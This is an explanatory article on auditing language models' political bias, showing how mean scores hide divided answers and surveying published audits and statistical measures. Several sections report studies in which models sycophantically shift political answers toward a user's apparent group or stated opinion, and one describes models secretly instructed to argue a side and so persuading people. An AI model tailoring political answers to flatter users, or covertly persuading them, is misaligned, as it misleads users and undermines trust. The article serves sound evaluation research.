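# Measuring how divided a language model's political answers are, beyond its average score

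## What an average bias score hides

Auditors usually measure a large language model's political bias by asking it political questions, placing each answer on a scale from one political pole to the other, and averaging the results. They count an average near the middle as neutral.

A model that gives a far-left answer half the time and a far-right answer the other half has the same average score as a model that gives a balanced answer every time, so readers of an audit that publishes only the mean can't tell the two apart. A commenter under *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether a model that lands in the perfect middle of a political test got there through diverse views that average out or through consistent centrism.

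### How an answer becomes a number

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question in exactly the same words can therefore get different answers. A draw is one answer sampled for one exact prompt, and the response distribution is the share of draws at each point on the political scale.

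A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures give more weight to the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. Suppose a model has to answer "favour" or "oppose" in one word, and gives "favour" a probability of 60% and "oppose" 40%. At temperature 1 it will answer "oppose" in about four draws out of ten. At temperature 0 it will answer "favour" every time, and the audit will show no division in its answers.

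The political scale is called a stance scale. In survey questions, the answer options provide the scale. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, asked models about using the US military to stop illegal border crossings, and offered five options from "Strongly favor" to "Strongly oppose". With free text, someone has to read each answer and place it on the scale, and now usually another language model, called a judge, does this. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had three judge models vote on a five-point scale. A 1 means that the answer sides entirely with pole A, a 2 that it sides substantially with A, a 3 that it is neutral or ambivalent, a 4 that it sides substantially with pole B, and a 5 that it sides entirely with B. The judges could also mark an answer as a refusal.

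Audits use different scales, so it helps to convert their scores to a common one. For a five-point scale, subtracting 1 from the score and dividing by 4 gives a stance score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, where 0.5 is neutral. A model's mean bias score is the average of its stance scores.

### The averages now in use

Chalkidis tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3 on three policy issues and three wars or conflicts. The prompts varied in the task (writing help, information or an opinion) and in the stance of the user who seemed to be asking, with 50 prompts for each combination under each of two ways of constructing prompts. For every combination he reported a mean lean:

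$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\text{stance}(k) - 3$$

Here stance(*k*) is the judges' score for the answer to prompt *k*, and *N* is the number of answers that were not refusals. The lean runs from −2 to +2, and dividing it by 4 and adding 0.5 gives a mean bias score. When neutral users asked for information on climate change through template-built prompts, GPT 5.4 mini leaned −1.63, well toward the side that treats the problem as urgent. When neutral users asked for its opinion on Israel and Palestine, the lean was 0.00. Chalkidis points out that a lean of 0.00 may mean that every answer was balanced or that answers favoring opposite sides cancelled out, and he lists among the study's limitations that the average is coarse.

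Averaging across topics creates another problem. When a neutral user asked for its opinion, GPT 5.4 mini leaned −1.03 on climate change and +1.16 on Russia and Ukraine. The mean, 0.07, is close to neutral, but it is meaningless because "pole A" stands for something different in each dispute. Chalkidis sensibly keeps the topics separate. An auditor who wants one figure for the whole model first has to align the scales, for example by putting left at the same end of each. Even then, a strong left-wing answer on one topic will cancel a strong right-wing answer on another.

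Some newer scores avoid cancellation by giving up direction. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote pairs of prompts describing the same breach of international law, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. A judge model compared the two answers on five dimensions: framing, severity, argument, legal standards and attribution of blame. Each dimension got 0 for no inconsistency up to 3 for a significant one. A pair can therefore score from 0 to 15, and the Political Bias Index is the mean over *n* pairs:

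$$\text{PBI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{d=1}^{5}s_{i,d}$$

where *s* is the score of pair *i* on dimension *d*, averaged over two readings with the answers in either order. Seven open-weight models scored between 2.87 and 4.96 on pairs of countries in conflict or tension. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the figure that matters most is the gap between these pairs and control pairs made of fictional or uncontested countries. The gap ran from 0.50 for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

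No pair can score below zero, so if a model favours Russia in one pair and Ukraine in the next, the two biases don't cancel out. But the index measures unequal treatment and doesn't place answers on a left-right scale. It would also be poor at detecting a model whose answers are merely inconsistent. Such a model would be about as inconsistent over two fictional countries as over two real ones, so subtracting the fictional controls would remove most of the effect. In any case, Abboud and colleagues ran nearly all of their prompts at temperature 0.

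OpenAI's audit of its own models, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five slants each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader model scores every answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst average scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores are also unsigned, meaning that left-wing and right-wing bias both raise them, so the average does not show whether a model's faults all lie on one side. OpenAI does break the results down by prompt slant, and found that strongly charged liberal prompts biased its models' answers more than charged conservative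 ones did.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with each pair covering one topic from two opposing viewpoints. Its main score, even-handedness, measures whether both requests got answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. All pairs count equally toward a model's score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic also reports how often the answers acknowledge opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1) and how often the model refuses (5%). Those models are now old, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still has a section on political bias.

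Bias scores can also be averaged from ratings by people instead of a judge model. In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which a representative sample of Americans read models' answers to contentious questions and said whether each was slanted, and which way. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each model. All the major models except Gemini came out noticeably left of centre. In this kind of average, left-slanted answers can cancel out right-slanted ones, and readers who disagree about the same answer can cancel each other out. An answer that half its readers find left-wing and half find right-wing averages out as unslanted.

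### A score that rewards consistency

Peng and colleagues saw the problem and tried to build a correction into the score. Their models date from April 2023 to September 2024, so the findings about particular models are history, but the method deserves a close look. They put each question to each model ten times, at temperature 1 where the model allowed it, and sorted the answers into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. The starting point is a directional score:

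$$D = \frac{N_{\text{Dem}} - N_{\text{Rep}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

It runs from −1 (all Republican) to +1 (all Democratic). Peng and colleagues note that a model which answers the same prompt both ways can look artificially neutral on this measure. So they bring in entropy, a standard measure of how widely a set of answers spreads over its categories:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p* is the share of answers in each of the three categories. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the stated range of 0 to about 1.58 requires it.) Entropy is 0 when all the answers fall in one category and reaches log₂3, or 1.58, when they divide equally among three. The final score multiplies the direction by a weight for consistency:

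$$W = D \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

The weight makes a split model look more neutral whenever it changes the score. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can only pull the score toward 0, which is also the score of a perfectly neutral model. With five Democratic answers and five Republican ones, *D* is 0 and the weight has no effect. With eight and two, *D* is 0.6, the entropy is 0.72, and the weight is 0.54, so the final score is 0.33. Peng and colleagues call a model left-leaning above 0.4 and center-left from 0 to 0.4, so the weight would move a model that answered this way throughout from left-leaning to center-left. For the presidential race, which has no neutral option, they divide the entropy by 1 instead of 1.58, and the same eight-to-two split scores only 0.17.

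The weight also treats all inconsistency alike. A model with six Democratic answers, four neutral ones and no Republican ones again has a *D* of 0.6, but its entropy is 0.97, so its weighted score is 0.23. The model that never sides with the Republicans therefore scores closer to neutral than the model that sides with each party some of the time.

The score does what its designers wanted if the aim is to find models with a strong and steady lean. They acknowledge that a value near 0 may reflect either neutrality or inconsistency, a distinction lost in the multiplication. Readers could tell an always-neutral model (both 0) from an evenly split one (*D* of 0, *H* of 1) if the designers had published *D* and *H* side by side.

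### Six models with the same average

A model can get a middling average by answering neutrally, by splitting its answers evenly between the two poles, or in other ways. In a hypothetical audit, two kinds of user ask two political questions, each with a stance scale from 0 to 1. One kind of user's wording suggests sympathy with pole 0, and the other's suggests sympathy with pole 1. The auditor samples two responses to each question for each kind of user, which gives eight responses per model. A dash marks a refusal.

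| Pattern | Question 1, pole-0 user | Question 1, pole-1 user | Question 2, pole-0 user | Question 2, pole-1 user | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly refusing | –, 0.5 | –, – | –, – | 0.5, – | 0.5 |
| Guessing at random | 0, 0.75 | 0.25, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipping between poles | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
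| Fixed opposite extremes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Matching the user | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 |

These numbers are constructed. A real random guesser would rarely average exactly 0.5 in eight draws, though it would get close over many. The refusing model averages 0.5 whether the auditor drops refusals, as Chalkidis does, or counts them as neutral. If it refused all eight times, dropping refusals would leave no average, while counting them as neutral would still give 0.5.

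The last three rows contain the same eight numbers, four 0s and four 1s. A chart of all the answers would show the extremes that the mean hides, but neither it nor any statistic computed from the pooled answers could distinguish the three models. The flipping model gives both answers to the same user asking the same question. The model with fixed extremes always answers a given question the same way, and its answers differ only between questions. The model that matches its users changes its answer depending on who asks. An auditor has to record the question and the prompt along with each score, and decide in advance which of these divisions to look for.

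### Which of them are neutral

According to Anthropic, there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it, but Hall's survey gives some idea of what the public wants. Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated the quality of unslanted answers much higher than that of slanted ones, including answers slanted toward their own party. The respondents judged single answers, so applying their preference to a model's whole pattern of answers is an inference. Of the six models in the table, only the first would reliably give such readers the answers they preferred.

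Even that model would have critics. Chalkidis observes that giving two sides equal weight is itself a choice with consequences. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and few people saw this as admirable balance. When the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side, an answer that scores 0.5 may be wrong.

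A refusal takes no side, so some people would accept it as neutral, but auditors disagree about how to score it. OpenAI counts a refusal without valid grounds as a form of bias. Poli-Bias counts a refusal against a model only when the model refuses for one country of the pair and not for the other. Anthropic reports refusals as a separate rate. Evasive answers are harder to detect than outright refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic reran part of its audit with GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed even though one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree.

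A model that guesses at random is statistically unbiased, but hardly anyone would want its advice. The model that flips between extremes is worse in one respect, because each person who asks gets an extreme answer, and the answers look neutral only when an auditor pools them. Most people would not call the model with fixed extremes neutral either, just as they would not call a voter neutral for having hard-left views on taxation and hard-right views on immigration. They might call it independent-minded, but a user who asks only about immigration would get partisan answers.

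The most contested pattern is matching the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. Chalkidis found a good deal of it, mostly in one direction. For example, GPT 5.4 mini moved toward users who favoured more open immigration but stayed near neutral with those who wanted restrictions. AI adoption was the exception, because answers leaned toward users on both sides. When users asked for information through the more natural, model-written prompts, the lean was −1.00 for those who sounded enthusiastic about AI and +0.56 for those who sounded sceptical. The two average −0.22, or a mean bias score of 0.45.

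A model that argued with equal force for whichever side the user took would fare differently in the two developers' audits. Under OpenAI's rules, amplifying the user's stance is a fault. Anthropic's even-handedness measure compares how well the model helps each side, so this model would do well on it, and only the separate rate of acknowledging opposing views would hint at anything unusual. Anthropic has a reason for this, since it wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and a persuasive essay written on request is poor evidence of what a model would say unprompted. The case is different when the user only wanted information.

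## Deciding which kind of division to look for

An auditor can look for division in a model's political answers between draws, between prompts or between questions. Division is between draws when answers differ across repeats of one exact prompt, so two people who type the same sentence can get opposite answers. It is between prompts when answers change only with the wording or the user. It is between questions when answers change only with the topic, so that everyone who asks about gun control gets answers favoring one side and everyone who asks about taxation gets answers favoring the other.

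### Three models and ten questions

Suppose an auditor asks three of the earlier hypothetical models ten political questions, ten times each. For each question, the user sounds left-wing in five of the draws and right-wing in the other five. All three models give only answers with stance scores of 0 or 1. The model that flips between poles gives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, on every draw. The model with fixed opposite extremes always gives 0 on five of the questions and 1 on the other five. The third model always gives the score that matches the side the user seems to be on.

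| Model | All 100 answers | Ten answers to one question | Five answers to one exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | about 50 at each pole | about 5 at each pole | usually a mixture |
| Fixed opposite extremes | 50 at each pole | all 10 at one pole | all 5 at one pole |
| Matching the user | 50 at each pole | 5 at each pole | all 5 at one pole |

As before, pooling the answers hides the difference between the three models. Analyzing the answers one question at a time identifies the model with fixed extremes, while analyzing them one prompt at a time identifies the model that answers by coin toss.

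Many audits draw only one answer per question. In such an audit, the coin-tosser and the model with fixed extremes both give about half of their ten answers at each pole, so they look the same. Asking the questions again would almost certainly distinguish them, because the model with fixed extremes would repeat all ten answers and the coin-tosser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. But if the auditor always wrote as the same user, the user-matching model would look like a steady partisan however many times the auditor repeated the questions.

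Published audits sometimes fail to separate the levels of division. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, such as who should govern Tibet, phrasing each question three ways. On the Kashmir dispute, eight of the nine models gave at least one answer that contradicted their others. Across all the prompting methods, which included arguments for one side and translation into local languages, a model's stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 model-issue combinations. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and took only one answer per phrasing. Some of the models that seemed to react to the wording may therefore have given a different answer by chance, and finding out how many would require sampling each phrasing repeatedly.

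In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) avoided most of this problem by running the models at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. He asked leading models about 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's texts. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4. Chance can't explain much of that gap, so at least Mistral's answers are really divided between prompts.

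### Division between questions

The largest study of division between questions is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters by giving the models the same decisions to make. Each model played a member of the House of Representatives voting on 1,221 bills, a Supreme Court justice taking a side in 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 two-option questions. The voter questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and covered subjects including abortion, policing and healthcare.

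Aldahoul and colleagues set the temperature to zero and checked that repeating a prompt gave the same answers. It nearly always did, with a median agreement above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study therefore can't detect division between repeated answers to the same prompt. Rewording the instruction changed the answers more. Among the 33 models that kept answering most of the questions, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.77 when the researchers changed a verb, such as "pretend" to "imagine", and about 0.62 when they told the model to answer as a language model instead of as a voter. The researchers take these figures as evidence that their results are robust. That seems fair for a model's overall lean, but many individual answers could still have changed sides at an agreement of 0.62.

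To measure inconsistency, they coded each conservative survey answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and took the variance of a respondent's 46 answers:

$$V = \frac{1}{46}\sum_{j=1}^{46}(a_j-\bar{a})^2$$

Here *a* is the answer to question *j* and *ā* is the respondent's mean. *V* is 0 if all the answers fall on one side and 1 if they split evenly. Because answers can take only two values, the variance depends only on the split and is easy to convert back into it. For bills, the researchers coded whether a model sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority, and for cases, whether it sided with the majority of Republican or Democratic appointees. For humans, they coded whether each person sided with or against their own party's majority. The last column below shows each published variance converted into the split that would produce it.

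| Who | Decisions | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (mean) | Survey | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Strong partisans (mean) | Survey | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
| Median voter | Survey | about 0.79 | 73 to 27 |
| Models (median) | Bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Legislators (median) | Bills | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Models (median) | Court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |
| Justices (median) | Court cases | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |

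On the survey, the models were about as consistent as strong Democrats and strong Republicans, and clearly more consistent than the median voter. This doesn't fit well with the paper's introduction, which likens the models' inconsistency to the median voter's. On bills, the variance of 0.66 means the models split closer to four to one between the parties, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe the split as essentially 50/50. Their description is right for the court cases. The coding is also hard to interpret for the many bills that majorities of both parties supported, because a single vote can match both parties.

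Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is conservative. If so, high variance on these decisions is more a sign of ignorance of party lines than of strong views.

Barmettler's referendums contain an even plainer example of division without ideology. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48, including 21 of the 23 proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 16 of the 17 where Yes was the conservative one. If we code those 40 votes as the American researchers do, Grok cast 22 conservative votes and 18 progressive ones, for a variance of 0.99. Voting No on almost everything thus gave Grok a variance as high as the models' median on Supreme Court cases.

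### How training changes the pattern

Companies build a chat model mainly by training a base model to predict text, then tuning it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to the base and chat versions of three older open-weight models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each version five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first, and kept its most common answer to each question.

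On a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06, the tuned versions clustered around −2.75 on the 2022 questions. The base versions scored near the centre, except for Llama at −1.73. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. It also made the models more consistent. The base versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. After tuning, their answers varied about as much as those of strong partisans.

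An audit that published only average positions would therefore have rated the base models as more neutral and missed that their answers were also more divided. But it isn't clear that the base models' mixed answers reflect views. The researchers had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked whichever option came first. This is an extreme case of position bias, the tendency to choose an option for its place in the list rather than its content. If the options stayed in a fixed order and the questions pointed in both political directions, such a model could look like a moderate with mixed opinions. The three models they kept were much less affected by the order of the options, with agreement above 0.85 between the two orders.

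### Do the extremes cancel out?

The study's main claim is that the models appear moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another. This would require a model to be moderate on average and to hold strong positions on both sides, but the survey results show neither.

Every model scored on the Democratic side of the survey scale. The most liberal, including GPT-4o and Gemma 27B, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the least liberal, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. No model, therefore, had a moderate average that could have resulted from extreme answers on opposite sides cancelling out.

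The positions on single issues were lopsided too. Aldahoul and colleagues put them on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat, 1 is the average strong Republican, and the median voter is at about 0.30. Roughly half of the positions were below 0, and only about 3% were above 1. Most of the variation was between very liberal and somewhat liberal, but there were exceptions. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative on policing.

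A model can also be "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" without giving any answer that an ordinary Democrat would find odd. That average covers thousands of people, many of whom depart from the party line on at least one question, so a model that gives the liberal answer to all five climate questions will score as more liberal than the average. Since each question had only two options, the survey could not measure how far to the left or right an answer was.

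The votes on bills support the claim better, because there the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. But a vote for a bill doesn't show how strongly the voter supports it, and if the models often couldn't tell which side was which, their votes are poor evidence of strong partisan positions.

The best evidence for offsetting comes from another part of the study. The researchers took 1,019 political conversations between real users and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three judge models then labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral, and all three gave valid labels for 883 conversations.

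| Answers from | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 points |

The net leans are almost the same, but Grok took a side in about a third of its answers and the GPT models in about a fifth. An average hides this difference. Grok's answers seem to be divided mainly between questions, since it leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems.

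Two things weaken the example. Agreement between the judges was modest, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Also, judging by the published percentages, roughly a third of Grok's conservative answers came from one category, requests for alternate histories about Nazi Germany, and going along with such a request may not make an answer "conservative".

### The same dispute about voters

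Aldahoul and colleagues took the idea of offsetting extremes from research on voters, where political scientists disagree about it. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of people who look moderate because they give a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Some hold centrist views on most issues. Some aren't paying attention to politics or to the survey. Others have genuine opinions that don't fit on a left-right line, such as someone who wants higher taxes to fund Social Security but would repeal Medicare.

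To estimate how many there are of each, they fitted a statistical model to the answers of 285,485 survey respondents. It has a different formula for each kind of respondent. The probability that person *i* says yes to question *j* is

$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Lambda\big(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)\big) & \text{if one left-right line describes the person}\\ \lambda_j & \text{if the person's views are idiosyncratic}\\ 1/2 & \text{if the person is inattentive}\end{cases}$$

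In the top line, *x* is the person's place on the left-right scale, *α* is the point on that scale where people switch between yes and no on this question, and *β* is how sharply they switch. The function Λ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In the middle line, *λ* is the rate of saying yes to question *j*, shared by everyone with idiosyncratic views.

Fowler and colleagues estimated that the left-right line best describes 72.8% of respondents, that 20.7% are idiosyncratic, and that 6.5% are inattentive. They concluded that many apparent moderates really are in the middle. When they checked this against two survey questions, the people they had classified as moderates were the most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, as centrists should. But by their estimates, idiosyncratic respondents still made up a little under half of those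 who scored near the centre.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the method was bound to find too many people who fit the left-right line. It lets people fall anywhere along the line but assigns all idiosyncratic people the same set of answer rates, which amounts to a single point. More people will be near a line than near a point, whatever their politics. If the point fits someone who is left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, the method has to place someone with the opposite combination in the middle of the line.

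They tested this on simulated voters. In one group of 5,000, each voter's views on 15 subjects were completely unrelated to each other, so no left-right line could describe them. The method still placed three-quarters of these voters on the line, disproportionately at its centre, which made people with jumbled views look like moderates.

This is a strong objection to the method, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Broockman and Lauderdale say only that the centrist reading "remains in doubt". Aldahoul and colleagues go further, citing the reply as arguing that most American voters are better described as holding strong opinions that offset each other. An earlier survey by Broockman, cited in the reply, gives that view some independent support. On the typical issue, only 18% of voters in the survey backed a policy more moderate than both parties' positions.

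For someone auditing a language model, the most useful part of the reply is its advice about data. A yes-or-no question can never identify a moderate view on that question, because a voter who opposes a $15 minimum wage may want $12 or may want none at all. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend scales of five or seven points that include moderate options. They also recommend asking the same people the same questions several times, so that the answers can be broken down like this:

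$$y_{ijt}=\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)+\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *y* is person *i*'s answer to question *j* on occasion *t*. The first term is the answer predicted by the person's left-right position. The second, *ν*, is a departure from that prediction that persists across occasions, such as a conservative's support for abortion rights. The last, *ε*, changes from one occasion to the next. A survey that asks each question once can't separate *ν* from *ε*.

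The same equation works for a model if draws take the place of survey waves. The model with fixed opposite extremes would have large values of *ν*, and the model that answers as if tossing a coin would have large values of *ε*. Repeating the questions is also far easier with a model than with a voter, since it takes seconds and each draw can start without memory of the last. Aldahoul and colleagues did not need repeated draws in their main comparison because they had set the temperature to zero. They could establish that the models' mixed answers were stable at that setting, but not how much the answers would vary for people who use a model at a higher temperature.

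### Division between users

The equation has no term for who is asking. That matters little in a survey of people but a lot for a chatbot, because a sycophantic model can give different users different answers to the same question, even if it answers each user consistently.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested separately whether a user's political identity and stated opinion lead models to be sycophantic. They wrote 450 political dilemmas on economic, welfare, energy, technology and foreign policy, and turned each into a short, double-edged news item. Thirteen models commented on the items under four conditions: the news alone, the news with a description of the user's political group, the news with an opinion the user had written, and the news with both. The nine political groups, from the Progressive Left to Faith and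 Flag Conservatives, came from a Pew Research Center typology of the American public. Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

All 13 models moved toward the politics they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by as much as 9 points to the right for right-wing groups and 7 to the left for left-wing ones. On a stance scale from 0 to 1, those are shifts of 0.45 and 0.35. If a model moved by these amounts for equal numbers of right-wing and left-wing users, its mean bias score would change by only 0.05.

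Stated opinions had a different effect. For each model, Fu and colleagues measured the gap between its answers to right-wing and left-wing users:

| Model | Gap from the user's group | Gap from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it leaned against whatever opinion the user had stated. Across the 13 models, those that reacted most to the user's group tended to react least to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). An auditor who tested for sycophancy only by stating opinions would have missed most of Kimi's. When the two cues conflicted, the group sometimes outweighed the opinion. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when told that a left-wing opinion came from a "Committed Conservative".

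The shifts caused by group descriptions were also harder to spot in any single answer than those caused by stated opinions. The judges flagged 18% of answers to the bare news item for ignoring trade-offs and treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% when a group description was included and 38% when an opinion was stated.

Most users would probably see smaller effects than these. Fu and colleagues explicitly asked the models for an opinion and described the user's political group in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the conversation. A real user is more likely to mention a job or a home town in passing. Human ratings of 100 answers also correlated only moderately with the judges' ratings (0.63). But the direction of the result is hard to dispute, and random variation between draws should account for little of it, because the models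 ran at temperature 0 or the lowest setting available. Audits that tell the model nothing about the user correspond to the first of the four conditions, so none of this division can appear in them.

### When division is a fault

Some researchers think a model's answers should be divided when the public is. Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of Americans support a policy and 40% oppose it, such a model would support it in about 60% of its sampled answers and oppose it in about 40%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would never express the view of the other 40%. If Broockman's 18% is typical, always giving a centrist answer might mean expressing a position that few people hold.

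The always-neutral model fails this standard on any issue where people are divided, and the coin-tosser passes only where people are split evenly between the extremes. The standard applies to repeated answers to one prompt. It does not justify a model that always takes one extreme on some questions and the opposite extreme on others, because that model never gives the other side's answer to any question.

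The standard makes most sense for research that uses models in place of survey respondents, where too little division is an error. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, told GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to answer 84 policy questions as a member of one of twenty demographic groups, and repeated each request twenty times. The answers were much more uniform than those of real people in the same groups. An auditor may therefore find little division between draws, even if the model's training data contain every opinion.

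An ordinary user, unlike a pollster, sees only one answer. If that answer is politically extreme, the user can't tell that the next person will get the opposite extreme.

An experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues gives some idea of the harm. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported each of four policy proposals, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. When the researchers had secretly told the model to argue for one side, people were 10.6 percentage points more likely to take that side than after chats in which the model had no such instruction. A model told to present both sides had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

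A model that argued for the left in half of its conversations and for the right in the other half would be neutral on average but would still change people's minds in both directions. The changes might not balance. In the experiment, conservative arguments multiplied the odds of a conservative response by 2.16, while liberal arguments multiplied them by 0.65, which is equivalent to dividing them by about 1.5.

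However, this evidence applies only to answers that try to persuade. Models that had a measured lean but were not told to argue had no detectable effect on opinions, so a divided model that only stated its position in a sentence might do little harm.

The two sides of this argument are partly compatible, because a model can report that the public is divided without being divided itself. Gong and colleagues also tested this approach by asking GPT-4o-mini what percentage of a group would choose each option. Its single reply was closer to the real distribution than the twenty role-played answers in 77% of cases. It slightly overstated the spread of opinion, while the role-played answers understated it by about ten times as much. Sorensen and colleagues describe a related idea, Overton pluralism, in which one answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. Both approaches present the minority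 view in every conversation, rather than in only 40% of them.

In a general-purpose assistant, answers at opposite extremes when the same prompt is run repeatedly are hard to defend, so they are the natural division to look for first. The next is division between users, and the clearest way to test for it is to request the same information while changing only the user's apparent politics.

Division between questions is the weakest evidence of a fault. The facts may favour the left on one issue and the right on another, so an accurate model would give left-wing answers to some questions and right-wing answers to others. An auditor can still report the pattern, but needs to look at the individual questions before calling it bias.

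## Collecting answers and placing them on a scale

How divided a model's answers look depends partly on which answers the auditor allows and how the auditor collects and scores them. Each of these choices can hide division or create it.

### Why two options are not enough

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, and many audits rely on them. The 46 survey questions that Aldahoul and colleagues gave their models all had two options. But such questions can't reveal any division within a single question that the mean doesn't already show. Code one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let *q* be the share of draws that give +1. The mean *m* and the variance *V* are then

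$$m = 2q-1,\qquad V = 1-m^2$$

so the variance adds nothing to the mean. The same is true of the bipolarization index, which scores how close a response distribution is to having half the answers at each pole (1 is a perfect match). With two options, the p=1 version of the index, which uses plain distances instead of squared ones, is twice the smaller share:

$$B_1 = 2\min(q,\,1-q) = 1-|m|$$

A model that answers "favour" in 70% of draws has a mean of 0.4, a variance of 0.84 and an index of 0.6. The mean determines both the variance and the index.

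Offering only two options also turns every answer into an extreme one. A model that would call the arguments on both sides equally good may pick a side at random if it has to choose. Its index will then be close to 1, the same as for a model that alternates between far-left and far-right answers. On a scale with a neutral point, the first model would score 0 and the second 1.

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) turned survey questions about gender into statements, had three small models rate them on scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, and compared the results with Americans' answers. The two-point ratings matched the survey much less well than the others, and using more than four points made little difference.

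### How many points, and how far apart

The next table gives the p=1 index for three constructed models, assuming the points on each scale are equally spaced. On the scale from 0 to 100, the mildly divided model answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half.

| Model | 2 options | 4 points | 5 points | 7 points | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always balanced, picking a side at random if there is no neutral option | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
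| Split evenly between the mildest answers on either side | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Split evenly between the poles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

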